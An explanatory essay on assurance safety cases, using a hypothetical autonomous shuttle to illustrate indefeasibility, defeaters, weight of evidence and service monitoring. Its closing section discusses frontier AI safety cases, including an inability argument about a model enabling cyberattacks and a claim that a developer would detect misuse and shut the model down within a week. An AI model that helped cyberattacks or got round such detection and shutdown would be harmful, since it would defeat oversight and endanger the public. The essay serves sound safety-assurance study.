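Now suppose that engineers test the stop after every ten hours of driving. If the stop breaks, the chance that the shuttle will need it before the next test is about 0.5 per cent with the safety layer and about 37 per cent without the layer. The safety case can credit the layer for this kind of failure only because engineers test the stop regularly.

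### Indefeasible arguments

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method of writing safety cases. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states that a finished argument should be indefeasible, meaning that engineers have considered and answered all credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt could change the decision. Some doubts may remain, but the engineers must have identified them. Engineers can stop working on the case when it meets this standard.

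Each step of the argument should be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if its subclaims are. A side-claim states any further conditions that the step needs. In the shuttle's case, the parent claim is the limit of 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, and the subclaims are the three figures. The side-claim is that each part's figure refers to the situations left over by the part before it, and that the shuttle cannot hit a person in any other way, such as by its doors striking someone at a stop.

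Stating these conditions in a side-claim gives an assessor a specific claim to challenge. A reader who saw only "10⁻¹ × 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴" might not notice that engineers had measured the last figure in easy situations.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating a failure rate in the claims themselves when a decision depends on it, as the shuttle's engineers do. The alternative is to claim that the shuttle is safe and then estimate confidence in the whole argument from outside it. This estimate can help compare two versions of a case, but it does not give a collision rate.

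### Defeaters and residual doubts

A defeater is a doubt about part of the case, written down as a claim of its own. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe three types. Each could apply to the claim about the protective stop:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording in which the stop fails to react to a crouching worker.
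- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The dummies in the tests might have reflected radar better than people do.
- An undercutting defeater concerns the inference. Tests on dry ground may be accurate and still not support a claim about wet ground.

Engineers can refute a defeater with an argument and evidence, change the shuttle or the claim to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby want refuted defeaters to stay in the file, because a later assessor may have the same doubt and can see how the engineers answered it. They allow residual doubts in a finished case only if the risk is negligible.

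Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the stop fails in one of every 1,000 situations that reach it, instead of one in 10,000. The expected collision rate is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

This is nearly twice the target, so the engineers can't accept the doubt as residual. They could lower the shuttle's speed limit, test the stop in harder situations or, if the stop is simple enough, try to justify a probability that its design is perfect.

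Counting defeaters is a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a "Baconian probability", which gives the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. With a score of 18 out of 20, the two open defeaters could be minor, such as paint and a missing signature, or serious, such as crouching workers and wet brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), sensibly relates confidence to the severity of the defeaters as well as their number.

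### Weighing the evidence

Good evidence should be likely if a claim is true and unlikely if it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby measure this with a formula from the statistician I. J. Good:

weight of evidence = log [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)],

where C is the claim and E the evidence. A weight of zero means that the evidence does not help to decide whether the claim is true.

Suppose the stop passes 3,000 tests with a dummy standing upright in daylight, but the assessor suspects that it fails too often with crouching workers and in similarly hard situations. The stop would probably pass these easy tests even if the assessor is right. These results are about equally likely either way, so their weight as evidence is close to zero.

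Suppose the engineers run 3,000 tests in the hard situations. A stop that fails once in 10,000 such situations has a 74 per cent chance of passing every test, while one that fails once in 1,000 has only a 5 per cent chance. The ratio of these chances is about 15, which is a weight of 1.2 in base-10 logarithms. If the stop passes every test, the assessor's doubt falls from 10 per cent to about 0.7 per cent, and the expected collision rate falls to 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is still slightly above the target, because the three original figures left no margin for the assessor's doubt.

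Assurance 2.0 also distinguishes what engineers measured from the useful conclusion they draw from it. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American warplanes in the Second World War. Planes that came back had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. Although this seemed to be a reason to armour the fuselage, the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes. The measurements covered only planes that had survived, and planes hit in the engine had often not returned.

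The shuttle trial could go wrong in the same way. If engineers took their list of hazardous situations from the safety layer's own log, the layer would appear never to miss any. They need a separate record, for example from the safety drivers and cameras along the route.

Additional evidence helps most when it would be surprising if the claim were false. After 3,000 successful tests in hard situations, another success in the same situations would be expected even if the claim were false, so it adds little. An analysis of the stop's software could add more, since it might reveal a timing fault that the tests would seldom trigger.

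### Deduction in an open world

Philip Koopman objects that a safety case for a system in an open world cannot be deductive. A claim that engineers have dealt with every situation on public roads would go beyond the evidence. The same claim about the shuttle would too, though to a lesser degree, because a worker might carry a large mirror across the road or lie down under a parked truck.

One reply, based on Bloomfield and Rushby's method, is that a deductive step guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true, and the method requires those premises to be plausible, not certain. Doubt about unlisted situations belongs in a side-claim, where people can challenge it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the parent claim, either the reasoning is wrong or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. Their short summary of the method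 also permits non-deductive steps if engineers mark them and examine them with special care.

This defends the form of the argument well, but it only moves the uncertainty into the side-claim. For a car in a city, a side-claim that engineers have identified every kind of hazardous situation could hardly be indefeasible. The same claim is easier to defend on an industrial site, where the operator can fence off the route, ban bicycles and limit speeds.

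Engineers can also make a more modest side-claim, for example that situations of a kind missing from the tests occur at most once in 1,000 hours. They can estimate this rate from how often the trial was still producing new kinds of situation towards its end. The argument would then include a number for the open world, which would be uncertain but which an assessor could check against later experience.

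### Grades in service

If the fleet of ten shuttles met its target, it would average one collision every 250 years, so accident records cannot show in any useful time whether the safety case is right. Engineers have to check claims lower down in the argument, as UL 4600 requires. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using safety performance indicators for this. Johansson and Koopman define these indicators as metrics, supported by data, that set a threshold on the validity of claims in an assurance case.

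In one of their examples, a self-driving car should stay at least a metre away from pedestrians. Coming closer may not cause a collision, but it indicates that something is wrong. If one car often comes too close, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the fault is probably in the design or the safety case.

For the shuttles, the number of demands on the protective stops is a particularly good indicator. If the claims in the safety case are right, there should be at most 40 demands a year on average across the fleet, or about three a month. If there are 12 in the first month, the claims are probably wrong, because that many would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 months. The operator would learn this long before a collision and could slow the shuttles down while engineers investigated.

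Bloomfield and Rushby argue that even an indefeasible case can need such monitoring, because the standard of indefeasibility applies to the critical overall claim, while the indicators concern lesser ones. If a problem with a lesser claim spreads to the critical claim, they attribute the failure to a deficiency in that particular case rather than to the standard. This is reasonable, but it means that engineers can believe a case is indefeasible and later find that it was not.

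Some changes remove support from a claim before any indicator moves. The table shows how they could affect the shuttle's labels.

| Change | Claims affected | Label until there is new evidence | Who has to act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the learned driving | All three, because the new version may create different situations | Safety layer unassured; stop assured only for the kinds of situation already tested | Developer |
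| Retraining the safety layer | The layer's miss rate, and the stop's failure rate because different situations may reach it | As above | Developer |
| Starting a night shift | All three | Both learned parts unassured at night; stop assured only if its tests included darkness | Site operator |
| Fitting different brakes | The stop's failure rate | Stop unassured | Whoever changes the brakes |

Retraining the learned driving component can weaken the claim about the protective stop, even if the stop itself is unchanged. Engineers can check a new version of the safety layer for new mistakes with little effort by replaying recordings of the 330 old situations. But the recordings won't include new situations that a retrained driving component might create. If engineers can show that a new version is very probably no worse than the old one, they can reuse some of the old evidence.

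The last column is an inference from the roles Bloomfield and Rushby describe. Developers build the safety case, assessors review it and may commission independent analyses, and the organisation that owns the risk must make sure somebody deals with the hazards. After any of the changes in the table, an independent assessor should therefore review the revised case before the operator relies on it again.

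Bloomfield and Rushby also expect assessors to write a short "sentencing statement" for users on why the system is safe and in what conditions they should use it. The shuttles' statement should list the software versions, permitted routes and hours, and changes that require a new review. They also advise considering how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone notices it and whether people could recover. The operator could limit that harm by bootstrapping from a single shuttle.

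### Confidence in safety cases for frontier AI

The three claims about the shuttle each have 95 per cent confidence. If the 5 per cent doubts are added together, confidence that all three claims are true is only 85 per cent. To reach 95 per cent for the whole set, engineers would need about 98.3 per cent for each claim.

Barrett and colleagues faced the same problem when they applied Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. They examined part of an "inability" argument, which claims that a model cannot cause a certain harm, in this case through cyberattacks. In early 2025, they thought such arguments might be adequate for the models of the time, but expected more capable models to need stronger arguments.

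One of their hypothetical claims is that the developer would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. The argument divides this into claims about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. It also needs a side-claim that the steps follow each other without delay. A successful test of the emergency procedure supports the claim about shutting down, but evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure counts against it as a defeater.

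The safety case fragment that Barrett and colleagues assessed numerically had only seven components. Each needed 99.3 per cent confidence for the main claim to reach 95 per cent. They doubt that anyone could justify such high figures, especially for judgements about future events, and a complete safety case would have many more components. They also point out that frontier AI has no equivalent of DO-178C or ISO 26262 to determine how much assurance work is enough.

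One attempt to make probability estimates more reproducible used a version of the Delphi method in which language models played all the experts who estimate the probability. This may make the estimates easier to repeat and inspect, but it does not make them accurate, and models that share the same mistakes could agree on a wrong number.

Engineers who write safety cases are also sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. The other five had no opinion or gave an unclear answer.

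The method of calculation caused part of the difficulty. Barrett and colleagues used two methods from Assurance 2.0, which multiply the confidence in each component or add up the doubts. In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending these for general use, because the result is always very low for a large argument and hardly depends on how the argument works. Their new method uses different rules for different kinds of step. If testing gives 95 per cent confidence in a claim and an independent analysis gives 90 per cent, they multiply the doubts (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005) to get 99.5 per cent confidence. But if the assessor is only 90 per cent confident that the two kinds of evidence are different enough, the result falls to about 89.5 per cent, which is less than testing alone seemed to provide.

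The new rules help when several pieces of evidence support the same claim, but they don't help much with the seven-day deadline, where every step has to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby still consider the older calculations appropriate there.

Barrett and colleagues nevertheless recommend assessing confidence in this way, because looking for numbers exposed weak points and led to better arguments. They also want people from outside the AI company to search for defeaters. They suggest the results might improve if the claims themselves contained a probability, as the shuttle's do. But nobody can run a trial of cyberattacks that have not been invented yet, as the shuttle's engineers can to count hazardous situations.
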